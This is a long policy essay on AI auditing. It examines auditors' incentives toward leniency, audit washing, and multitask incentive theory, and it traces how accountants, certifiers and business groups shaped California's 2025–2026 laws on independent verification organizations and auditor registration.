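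Auditors can also have a financial reason to be lenient with the clients who choose them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audit regimes in nine industries and summarised the incentive of auditors chosen by their clients as "Lenient for re-selection", and that of auditors appointed by a public body as "Quality for re-selection". These labels describe idealised types drawn from earlier research, and the study did not measure how well any of the regimes worked. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), a version of the same research, attributes the risk of leniency to the prospect of repeat business. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small, which makes them more likely to become financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess.

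Refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure entirely. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators need developers' cooperation to get access to the next model, so they may soften their findings to keep that cooperation. They also accept that auditors competing for contracts may resort to "rubber stamping". The evidence on whether auditors actually give in includes an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat and the history of credit ratings.

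### Why checks drift toward procedures

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) explains why audits can become narrow without anyone acting dishonestly. Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability that exceed what auditors can do. Auditors can't observe everything an organisation does, but they can check its internal controls, so organisations formalise their work and keep records that auditors can follow. A hospital inspector, for instance, will find it easier to confirm that a complaints procedure exists than to find out whether staff listen to patients.

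As a result, an organisation may have excellent records and poor outcomes. Power argues that audits also impose their own values and can harm the organisations they examine. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he answers critics of the book with a later model of the audit trail as a "formative process", in which keeping records for an auditor gradually changes how people do their work.

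The Illinois law and the White House accord both fit Power's description, because each asks an outside auditor to examine a developer's internal controls.

Sellers have a commercial reason to like standard checks. A firm that writes a checklist can use it for many clients and train junior staff to apply it. An open-ended investigation needs scarce experts each time, and the client can't predict its price or its result. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook, because its harms were too diffuse for any simplified template. Other firms were more willing to work with a vague mandate. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes large online platforms commission audits that cover broad risks to society, and AI Now reports that Deloitte proposed applying its own methods where none was specified.

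But not every seller gains from criteria that are easy to check. At the higher audit levels in Brundage and colleagues' proposal, which employees of several evaluators helped write, auditors would see more of a company's non-public information and rely less on its own statements. A specialist laboratory may lobby for difficult tests that only its own staff can run, while a large accounting firm would benefit more from a standard review of controls. If sellers do influence the rules, the kind of rule they push for should depend on what they already know how to do.

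By Power's argument, legislators might also choose a review of controls even if no audit firm had ever contacted them, because they need a check that someone can complete by a deadline and sign. The Illinois legislature chose a compliance audit even though no audit firm was among the groups that reportedly asked for changes. A narrow rule is therefore weak evidence of sellers' influence unless it also contains something that a seller requested.

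### Audit washing

Critics use the term audit washing for audits that give a company credit it hasn't earned. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* says inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, provide "false assurance of compliance with norms and laws". It warns that a poor audit can do more damage than no audit, by excusing a badly designed system and making people more willing to accept it. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies' internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing", and that audits and standards led by industry lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

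A weak audit does this damage only if people trust it too much. In the example with three auditors, a reader who knew about the auditor shopping would treat a pass as slight evidence of safety and would not be harmed, but one who didn't know might deploy a system they would otherwise have tested themselves. To show that audit washing has done harm, a critic would need to find people who acted differently because of the report.

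In a critique whose latest sources date from March 2023, AI Now argues more broadly that audits and impact assessments are displacing firm prohibitions and other structural rules, because companies can treat a procedure as one more cost of doing business. At a congressional hearing in 2022, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce said it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and supported voluntary frameworks like NIST's. His testimony shows what many of the audited companies wanted, but not that audit firms wanted the same thing or that legislators would have passed stricter rules if audits had not been available.

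AI Now also classifies auditors differently from most AI laws. It calls an auditor hired by the company being audited a second party, and reserves "third party" for journalists, researchers and others who have no contract with that company. By that definition, much of the assurance industry sells second-party audits. AI Now credits the audits that did most to mobilise the public, such as the 2018 *Gender Shades* study of commercial face analysis, to third parties, who did not have to sell their audits to the companies they criticised.

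### How measuring one kind of safety work can reduce another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the standard economic model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Their main example is paying teachers for pupils' test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also drop activities that encourage curiosity or clear writing, which the tests don't cover. In AI, the developer is in the teacher's position, and the legislature or customer is in the employer's. Whether the developer runs a required benchmark is measured, but its work looking for failures that nobody has thought of yet mostly isn't.

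In the model, the worker chooses an amount of measured effort, m, and unmeasured effort, u. The employer gains a benefit B from both, and the worker bears a cost C. If the employer can measure m exactly, and the worker does some of each kind, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is:

bonus = Bₘ − Bᵤ × (Cₘᵤ / Cᵤᵤ)

Here Bₘ and Bᵤ are the benefits of a little more measured and unmeasured effort. Cₘᵤ is the amount by which extra work on one task raises the cost of doing more of the other, and Cᵤᵤ is how fast the cost of additional unmeasured work rises as the worker does more. When the two tasks compete for the same hours, Cₘᵤ is positive, and the bonus should be smaller than the benefit of the measured work alone would suggest, possibly even negative. When one task makes the other easier, Cₘᵤ is negative and the bonus should be larger. For example, logs that a developer keeps for its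 auditor might also help its engineers investigate an unexpected failure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result about a home-improvement contractor. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The contractor will do some work without a bonus and has no preference about how to divide the time between the two. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all their effort into meeting the deadline, so the owner does best by paying a fixed price.

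A numerical example shows how the same rule can help or harm. Suppose a developer's measured work, m, and unmeasured work, u, reduce risk by 2√m + 4√u. The square roots mean that each extra unit of either kind of work achieves less than the one before, and the 4 in front of √u means that unmeasured work is more productive.

| Situation | Measured work (m) | Unmeasured work (u) | Total spending | Risk reduction |
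| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer spends 4 units as well as it can | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 | 8.9 |
| A certificate requires m = 3 and the budget stays the same | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7.5 |
| A mandate requires m = 8 and the budget rises to 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 11.3 |
| The developer spends 10 units as well as it can | 2 | 8 | 10 | 14.1 |

The certificate makes the public less safe even though the developer does almost four times as much certified work. The mandate cuts unmeasured work from 3.2 units to 2, but it requires so much more measured work that total spending rises enough to make the public safer. With m at 8, unmeasured work could fall to about 0.7 units before the public would be better off without the mandate.

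A supporter of the mandate would compare 11.3 with the original 8.9, while a critic would compare it with the 14.1 that the same money could have bought. The critic's comparison is fair only if some feasible rule would have achieved that better split. The example also assumes that a developer left alone spends its safety budget wisely. If the developer would otherwise do no safety work, even the harmful certificate would increase risk reduction from 0 to 3.5.

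To tell which of these cases it is in, a legislature would need to know what companies spent before and after the rule, and which projects they stopped. It can't tell from the number of certificates or the pass rate.

### Whether anyone can enforce a duty that nobody measures

Supporters of measurable audits reply that the alternative is often no enforcement. A law could require developers to look hard for unknown dangers, but an inspector would struggle to prove that a company hadn't looked hard enough. Illinois's auditors face the same difficulty when developers' own frameworks contain vague promises.

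Financial auditing offers some evidence for this reply. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites a study which found that auditors made fewer errors and became more independent after Belgium moved toward more rule-based standards. Another study found that inspections by America's audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, improved quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market. *Outsider Oversight* also warns that very detailed standards can encourage box-checking and leave auditors less able to handle unusual cases. Detailed standards may help less in AI, because financial auditors work with accounting rules that have had decades to settle.

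Farley and Lansang (2025) are more optimistic in *AI Auditing*. They expect mandatory professional audits, with set standards and government oversight, to start a "virtuous cycle" in which the public comes to value audits and legislators require more of them. That could happen if early audits find important problems, but if they mostly test what is easy to test, the cycle would spread a poor method.

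Brundage and colleagues argue that rigid auditing standards lead to box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a favorable opinion. They propose keeping the goals stable and letting auditors change their methods as AI changes, with an oversight body checking the auditors' work. Auditors could then investigate unexpected problems outside the original scope. But the oversight body would have to judge whether an auditor had been flexible or merely lenient, which brings back some of the problem of measurement.

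AI Now is hostile to audits in its critique, but it does not reject measurement. It contrasts broad audits with investigations by regulators. For example, Australia's competition authority examined the travel website Trivago's algorithm for violations of a clearly stated standard. The disagreement is largely about who chooses the standard and whether failing it has consequences.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways to protect unmeasured work without measuring it. An employer can restrict the activities that compete with it, or give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A government could forbid a developer to release a model while its safety staff were investigating a serious failure. The government wouldn't know how good the investigation was, but the company would have less reason to rush it. A developer could also separate the team that prepares for audits from the team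 that looks for new dangers, so that an approaching audit didn't take up everyone's time. Lawmakers could also make developers liable for harm, since a court can respond to an injury without having measured the precautions beforehand. Some reformers would build on this by replacing hired auditors with insurers. Measures such as a ban on early release give assurance firms little to sell, so legislators are less likely to hear about them from the industry that advises them on audits.

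## Accountants, certifiers and software companies on who may audit AI

Established audit and certification firms don't share the critics' doubts about paid audits, but they want rules on who may sell them. They complain that AI auditing lacks agreed standards and qualified people, and they want governments to fix that now. Associations of companies that would have to buy the audits make the same complaint, but they say governments should not require audits until those standards and people exist.

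### What established auditors want

Desai argues that an audit under the White House accord will be worth trusting only if the auditor can prove its independence, which "isn't something you simply declare". She warns that if an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and then reports favourably, customers who don't know what it left out could mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system, so she wants reports to state their scope and limits. If an evaluator finds a serious cybersecurity weakness and the developer disputes the finding or pushes to narrow the work, she says, the evaluator must be able to stand by its evidence. But even with the safeguards she lists, such as minimum qualifications and disclosure of conflicts, the developer would still choose and pay the evaluator.

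Desai, an assurance professional herself, thinks neither a background in assurance nor one in technical evaluation qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Assurance professionals know how to examine governance and internal controls, and technical evaluators know how models behave. She also warns against making assurance so expensive that smaller developers can't take part.

Patrick Sullivan, a vice-president at the audit firm A-LIGN, wrote about the subject three days later in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). The full headline says the accord "needs rules for people like me", and the summary says that a credible audit market protects the public and also protects auditors who work carefully "from being undercut by those who don't". A-LIGN's page about him, *Patrick Sullivan*, lists audits against SOC 2, the information security standard ISO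 27001 and the AI management standard ISO 42001 among the company's services.

The summary is unusually explicit about the commercial motive. Minimum standards would help firms like A-LIGN by removing some of their cheaper competitors. People who don't sell audits have also worried about undercutting. In 2024 Senator John Hickenlooper said a baseline for AI audits could prevent a race to the bottom in which companies hire the cheapest auditor. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

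The accounting profession made its case at greater length in 2025 in *AI assessments*, a paper by the accounting firm EY, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). The paper says an effective assessment has to define what will be examined, how, and by whom. It says a credible assessor should have technical and legal knowledge, be free of conflicts of interest and answer to a professional code, such as the accountants' own international code of ethics. In a foreword, IFAC's chief executive writes that accountants are "already equipped" to evaluate systems and apply consistent frameworks.

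EY sells audits, consulting and technology risk services, so it would profit if AI assessment came to resemble accountancy. The paper only asks policymakers to consider what role "voluntary (or mandated)" assessments could play, but it is much more definite about the qualities an assessor should have. Based on Stigler's theory, we would expect it to request both guaranteed customers and limits on competitors, but only the request for limits is clear.

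EY's range of services also raises the conflict Desai warned about, in which a firm designs a developer's controls and later assesses them. Two days before her column appeared, EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which advises company directors. One of its four authors is a partner in risk consulting, and another leads EY's work on AI in its assurance business.

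### Whether accountants' methods work on AI

In February 2024, EY's global chief technology officer, Nicola Morini Bianzino, was less confident than IFAC had been in its foreword. In Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*, he said AI audits might resemble a bank's risk management more than a certifying mark, because "honestly, I don't know technically how we would do that". In the same article, KPMG's chief operating officer described a more limited product, an attestation about whether data sets are accurate and follow certain standards.

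In the nearly three years since that remark, accountants have found something they can certify. A paper from EY describes how an auditor could use ISAE 3000, the profession's general standard for assurance outside financial statements. The auditor would confirm that it has no conflicts of interest, learn the subject, gather evidence, compare it with published criteria and give a conclusion. The paper's worked example takes its criteria from ISO 42001.

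That example avoids Morini Bianzino's problem without solving it. The auditor reaches a conclusion about the company's management system, and a well-managed company can still release a dangerous model. EY acknowledges that an assessment can become out of date as a model's results drift, and that words such as "fairness" may be too vague for an auditor to give assurance on.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, quotes a blunter critic of ISO 42001 who works in AI auditing. The interviewee said a company could satisfy some of the standard's criteria with very little work or with an enormous amount, and "if I could build a Walmart between the two," the standard isn't very useful. Qualifications for auditors would not help much with this problem, because two excellent auditors could both be right to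 pass companies that had done very different amounts of work.

Accountants have a stronger argument when they cite their experience of policing auditors, because AI auditing has nothing like America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. But the accounting profession's own rules are changing. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. Cohn (2026), in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*, reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants is reconsidering its independence rules as private equity and new technology change the industry. A legislature that copied "accounting standards" into an AI law would therefore have to decide whether it meant the current standards or any the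 profession later adopts.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, the columnist Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made when decisions are taken. An auditor who arrives a year later can do little if nobody wrote down why the company made a decision.

### What a profession of AI auditors could achieve

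Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, write standards or train auditors. Nearly all favoured some form of certification for individuals or accreditation for firms. They thought it could screen out incompetent assessors, make results easier to compare and help small firms prove their quality to customers. Two also wanted regulators to be able to act against assessors who violated professional norms.

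The interviewees were much less sure what a certificate would prove. One, who works in assurance, said some certificates only look nice while others show real ability, "but it's hard to know which". Experienced people might not bother to get one, and Groves and colleagues point out that a certificate could then become a sign of inexperience. It could also go out of date quickly. One evaluator said the methods for testing AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A general certificate might also lead someone to approve a hospital or banking system they don't understand.

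The interviewees also disagreed about who should issue the certificates. Many suggested their own organisation, both for this role and for leading the writing of standards. Some may have been right, but they can't all have been, and whichever organisation is chosen will have influence over its competitors' right to trade. The study says that without a trusted body supported by government, the industry risks capture by actors with other motives. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these opinions are, but they show that insiders recognise the danger.

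Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and law. Their interviewees thought a team should cover all three because few individuals could. An accreditation scheme based on that idea would judge a firm's combined skills, so an accounting firm could fill gaps by hiring machine-learning engineers, and a laboratory by hiring people who know how to document evidence.

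### What licensing has done in other occupations

Under certification, customers can still hire someone without a certificate, whereas licensing makes it illegal for unlicensed people to do the work. Licensing therefore protects the public more from incompetence, but it also protects existing firms more from competition. Economists have studied both effects, though not yet for AI auditors.

The evidence on licensing across occupations is discouraging. A 2015 White House review, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, found that stricter rules came with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies and with significantly higher prices in 9 of 11. Most of this research concerns how strict a licence is, so it is weaker evidence on whether an occupation should have one at all.

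Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, studied accounting, the occupation closest to AI auditing. American states raised the education required of certified public accountants to 150 credit hours, roughly a fifth year of university, at different times, which allowed Barrios to compare them. The rule reduced the number of people entering the profession, deterring strong candidates as well as weak ones, and Barrios found no sign that the accountants who qualified under it were better.

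Licensing has clearly helped in some cases. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied the laws that American states and cities passed for midwives between 1900 and 1940. They found that requiring a licence cut maternal deaths by around 7%.

One plausible reason for the difference is that the midwifery laws set a minimum standard where there had been none, while the accounting rule raised a standard that was already high. AI auditing resembles midwifery before those laws, because almost anyone can offer it. But health officials in 1920 knew some practices that made childbirth safer and could require them. Nobody yet has a comparable list of practices for frontier AI, so a licensing board would have to test for something else, and the easiest things to test are degrees, years of experience and knowledge of auditing standards.

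Those criteria suit established firms. METR or Apollo Research could fail them while being better than most accountants at discovering what a model can do. A licensing test that required applicants to find faults the examiner had planted in a model would be harder to run, but it would exclude fewer of the people with the scarcest skills. Neither Desai nor EY asks for an accounting qualification, so this warning concerns how legislators might carry out their requests, not the requests themselves.

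Demanding rules can also concentrate a market even if they don't require auditors to have a licence. One AI auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audit requirements in Europe's Digital Services Act were so logistically difficult that they seemed designed to "hand off a market to the Big 4", meaning Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The auditor thought this had more or less happened. But the auditor competes with those firms, and difficult requirements might improve audits even if they reduce the number of auditors.

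### Why business associations say it is too early

Opponents of audit mandates faced two California bills in 2025, both introduced by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. AB 1018 would have required third-party audits of automated systems that private companies use to make decisions about people. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and meet minimum standards.

The Business Software Alliance (2025) wrote to a state Senate committee in August to oppose AB 1405. The group said AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct, and enough resources to do the work. It saw no guarantee that these would exist by 2027, when the bill's requirements would begin. It also objected to a single state writing its own standards while ISO and other international bodies were working on theirs.

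BSA did support requiring companies that develop or use high-risk AI to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments, which are written studies of how a system could affect people. These methods are familiar from privacy law, and companies could start using them quickly. But companies would do this work themselves, so nobody outside would have to check that the assessments were honest or complete.

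The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar case at a hearing of the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) on 8 July. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing, the Chamber's Laura Bennett called AB 1405 "premature". She said that a register without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust". Enrolment could mislead customers if they took it as a mark of quality when the state had checked very little.

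Companies that sell audits and companies that would have to buy them can belong to the same association. BSA's letter lists both EY and OpenAI as members. EY cites a BSA policy document in its paper when it says that third-party assessments may be more credible than internal ones, and BSA cites the same document in its letter when it says that the auditing industry isn't ready. These citations don't show that EY approved the letter.

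### Whether waiting would help

The associations were right about the state of the market, and it is reasonable to delay a compulsory audit that nobody can perform well. The UK government wants AI assurance to grow, but decided in 2025 that the market was too immature for it to accredit firms directly. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which represents neither buyers nor sellers, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

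BSA's complaint that no robust framework governed auditors' conduct is harder to defend as an objection to AB 1405, which BSA then opposed even though the bill would have begun to create such a framework. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the Chamber and its allies objected that the bill would impose a mandatory auditing regime. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described the bill more narrowly, as creating an enrolment process and minimum standards for audits done under any state statute, and the bill's sponsor told the July hearing that it did not require anyone to have an audit.

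BSA's best answer is that the two bills would have worked together, with AB 1018 requiring audits and AB 1405 approving the auditors. That would justify delaying AB 1018 while California tried out AB 1405, since the state already required audits of some government systems and could have learned from those. The Chamber opposed both bills. In its letter on AB 1018, the California Chamber of Commerce (2025) called the bill a "cost driver" and objected that it covered businesses of every size and even lower-risk uses of AI. Better auditors would not resolve that objection to the bill's breadth.

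The evidence on AB 1018's cost was inconsistent. LAist reported that the state's Judicial Council expected the bill to cost up to $300 million a year, while the California Department of Technology had concluded that no state agency used a high-risk automated system. Both findings cover only the public sector and concern the bill as a whole, so they are of little use in estimating what audits would have cost private companies.

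BSA also gives no date or condition in its letter for accepting compulsory outside audits. It asks governments to support international standards instead, and notes that one ISO committee had already published more than 20 AI standards. Unless someone says which further standard is needed, opponents of compulsory audits can always point to another still in preparation.

Waiting may also prevent the improvement the associations say they are waiting for, because few firms will train auditors for customers who may never come. An interviewee in *Going pro?* who works in AI auditing suggested announcing that annual audits would become compulsory in 2027, which would have given the industry a couple of years to prepare. The interviewee would gain from such a law, but Hadfield and Clark argue for fixed dates for the same reason. The danger is that auditing methods won't be ready by the date, and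 companies will have to buy whatever audits are on sale.

At least one BSA member, OpenAI, is no longer waiting for the audit profession to mature. It supported the Illinois audit law and, as Stan reports, has agreed to hire an external auditor under the White House accord. OpenAI's change weakens the claim that legislators must wait for a mature profession before requiring any audits, but it doesn't prove that AB 1018 was practical. Auditing a handful of frontier developers is a much smaller job than auditing every business in California that uses software to screen tenants or job applicants. Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit duty. A legislature worried about readiness could do the same and require a public review of auditors' methods before the duty begins.

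## What auditors and their allies obtained in California's audit laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires any company to buy an audit. California publishes every draft of its bills, with lists of supporters and opponents, so anyone can see which changes helped sellers of AI assurance, but it is harder to find out who asked for those changes.

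### The accusation against Dan Hendrycks

The argument about self-interest started in 2024 with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take safety precautions and hire an outside auditor every year. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, co-sponsored the bill. That July, critics pointed out that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI safety testing and might win customers if the bill passed. Hendrycks replied that he was working in the public interest, and he gave up his stake in the company.

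The accusation showed that Hendrycks had a possible motive, which he then removed, but not that Gray Swan's prospects had affected the bill's text. No auditor gained a customer from SB 1047, because Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, reproduced among the legislative records in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security".

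### The audit duties that legislators removed in 2025

Several bills in the next session would have created customers for auditors directly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes the audit duties in their earlier versions:

- SB 53, now California's frontier AI law, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The attorney general would have received the results.
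- SB 243, now the state's law on companion chatbots, would have required regular audits and a public summary of the results.
- SB 503, a bill on bias in health care AI, would have required developers to submit their systems to outside auditors and publish a summary.

All three duties were dropped. AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots, lost a similar duty before Newsom vetoed it. The committee found that no bill requiring independent audits of AI had yet become law in California, "despite numerous attempts".

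This record is poor evidence that auditors control AI legislation. A compulsory annual audit is worth far more to them than a place on a register, and the audit requirement was removed four times. That outcome fits Stigler's expectation that a small occupation with rich, organised customers will struggle to win favourable laws. But the removals don't show how hard audit firms fought, since a firm that never lobbied would have had the same result.

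The committee found a possible explanation in a letter opposing AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations. The groups complained that AI auditing was immature and said auditors should be "standards-bound professionals" with certified credentials, a duty of confidentiality and legal liability for misconduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may perform them. It took the field's immaturity, which opponents had cited against requiring audits, as a reason to regulate auditors first.

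### How SB 813 stopped protecting certified developers from lawsuits

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. A month later its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private AI certifiers, which he later renamed IVOs. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the later versions.

| Version | Who would oversee the private assessors | What a developer would get from a good result |
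| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | The attorney general | A defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The attorney general, who would also set minimum requirements and rules on conflicts of interest | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which evidence could overcome |
| January 2026 | A commission whose members could not work for AI developers or own their shares | Verification by an IVO, with no presumption in court |
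| June 2026 | A seven-member commission that included two people from AI businesses | A result against the state's minimum or advanced standards |
| July 2026 | The same commission, with a practising accountant in place of the accountants' regulator | The same, plus an audit that courts would treat as relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026 (enacted) | The Government Operations Agency | An audit that courts treat as relevant but not conclusive, with no state safety standards |

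Certifiers would have gained most from the March 2025 version. An applicant would have written its own plan for auditing developers, and the attorney general could not have modified it. A private company could then have chosen the tests, applied them and given its customers a defence in court. Developers facing large damages claims would have had good reason to pay for that defence.

By January 2026 the bill no longer included the protection. CalMatters lists Consumer Attorneys of California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Children's Advocacy Institute among the bill's opponents, but doesn't say when they took their positions. The protection probably explains the attorneys' association's opposition, because the association represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people.

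In June McNerney also dropped the January limits on who could serve as a commissioner and reserved two of the seven seats for businesses that develop or deploy AI. That mainly helped the companies that IVOs would assess. It may also have helped IVOs a little, since the January text had barred commissioners from working for an IVO until a year after they left.

The committee's analysis names Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813, meaning the outside group promoting the bill, but the final Senate analysis lists the bill's author as its source. Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, had registered its support by the July hearing. So had the company Meridian Governance, the Omidyar Network, the state's Little Hoover Commission, and several privacy, children's and AI safety groups. TechNet, a technology trade association, and a Los Angeles-area business group opposed the bill, and the California Chamber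 of Commerce opposed it unless McNerney amended it. By the final vote in August, Anthropic had joined the supporters.

### What the July amendments offered accountants

The July amendments to SB 813 are the clearest sign in the bill's history that a particular profession influenced it. In the June text, a minimum standard would have tested whether an AI system met "minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, and security requirements" under state law. The July text kept those words but applied them to the system's operational effectiveness and to the design and implementation of the internal controls around it.

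Accountants use similar language in SOC 2 reports, which cover the design of a company's controls and, in the longer form, whether they operated effectively. But the July text applied "operational effectiveness" to the AI system itself, so an auditor could not have met the standard by looking only at procedures. By mid-August the bill also required the minimum standards to include criteria for foreseeable risks and for whether the remaining risk was appropriate, which in June it had required only of the advanced standards. On balance, these drafts kept the focus on safety rather than shifting it to paperwork.

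Other July changes favoured accountants more plainly. The June text had reserved a seat for the president of the California Board of Accountancy, the state body that licenses and disciplines accountants, or a designee. The July text gave that seat instead to a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession" and had experience selling assurance on AI and other technology.

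The commission would also have been required to consult, whereas in June it was only allowed to. Certified public accountants came first on the list of nine groups, but the duty was weak because the commission only had to consult "as appropriate with any of" them. Two other changes were probably worth more to audit firms. The commission would have had to align its standards with existing audit and assurance standards as far as practicable. It would also have had to let companies reuse reports prepared for similar requirements, so firms that already sold such reports could have sold the same work twice.

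According to the committee's analysis, Encode, an AI policy group, prompted some of the July amendments. Encode had asked for the legislature to appoint a meaningful share of the commissioners, and McNerney gave the legislature two of the seven appointments. The analysis attributes the changes that helped accountants only to "further stakeholder feedback".

### What was left of SB 813 by September

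Most of what accountants had gained lasted less than eight weeks. On 24 August McNerney removed the commission, along with the accountant's seat and both sets of standards. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. The Chamber of Commerce had argued that seven people could not have enough expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. Either objection could explain the decision.

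The 24 August text had defined an audit as a check on whether a system met minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements. Two days later, McNerney amended the bill again to define it as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed for compliance with state law. The change seems to favour firms that audit paperwork, but McNerney may have made it only to match AB 1405. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had put the same definition into that bill the day before, and the two legislators had designed their bills to work together.

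The 26 August amendments also let an IVO take payment from the company it assessed, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The text from two days earlier had required an IVO to be free of any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on that company, and the final text dropped the word "financial". A summary for the Assembly's final vote still said that IVOs must "be financially independent". That overstates the requirement, since an IVO could earn most of its income from a single developer unless the agency's criteria prevent it.

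Accountants lost their place on the consultation list in the same round of changes, but they kept the provisions on aligning with existing standards and reusing reports, which now apply to the agency.

The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to:

- decide what an IVO applicant must submit, including its benchmarks and methods;
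- write criteria for designation that cover expertise, conflicts of interest and independence;
- set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO;
- convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

An IVO must report each year on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

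The definitions also leave unclear who can be an IVO. An IVO has to be an "AI auditor", which the law defines as someone who conducts audits of internal controls, but it need not audit compliance with state law to register. In its letter of support, Anthropic distinguished auditors, who check controls, from IVOs, which "technically assess advanced AI models themselves". A laboratory that only tests models would fit Anthropic's description but might not fit the legal definition, so the agency will have to settle the matter when it writes its criteria.

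One clause could still bring auditors customers. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed "a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant evidence. The Business Software Alliance objected that the law doesn't specify the standards and that companies might feel they needed a voluntary audit. The objection is reasonable because the agency only has to identify and consider existing standards, so a company can't yet know which audit would help it in court. The benefit is still far smaller than the defence certifiers could have offered their customers under the first version.

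### The register of auditors in AB 1405

Bauer-Kahan's bill moved more slowly. It stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025, and she rewrote it on the Senate floor when it advanced again a year later. CalMatters records both versions.

| Subject | July 2025 version | Enacted version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must register | Auditors doing audits that a state law requires | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of controls needed for compliance with state law |
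| Start date | 2027 | 2029 |
| Working for the client afterwards | Barred for 12 months after the audit | Individuals can't seek or accept a job while taking part in the audit |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific ban | Banned, including controls the auditor helped to design |
| Procedures on file | Detailed enough for an outsider to judge the audits | A list of standards used and the basis for any claims of accuracy |
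| Limits of the audit | No duty to describe them | The report must describe gaps in scope, evidence and access |
| Licensed accountants | Same rules as everyone else | Treated as meeting the report and independence rules if they follow their profession's own |

From 2029 it will be illegal to sell these audits without registering. This makes registration more like licensing than certification, but the agency won't test applicants. A firm registers by paying a fee and supplying its contact details, qualifications, a description of up to 500 words and an outline of its procedures. Buyers therefore won't learn much about an auditor's competence from the register. The public will have a place to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate those reports and remove an auditor.

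California still doesn't require private developers to have audits, so under the 2025 text an auditor could have ignored the register until some other law required an audit. Because the enacted definition is wider, a developer that voluntarily hires someone to check the controls it needs to comply with SB 53 will have to use a registered auditor.

Some of the independence rules became stricter and others looser. The ban on auditing one's own work deals with the conflict that Desai described. But the original ban on taking a job with the client for a year after an audit is gone, so an auditor's employee can approve a company's controls and immediately apply to work there. Under the law, reasonable payment for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest, so the client can still choose and pay its auditor.

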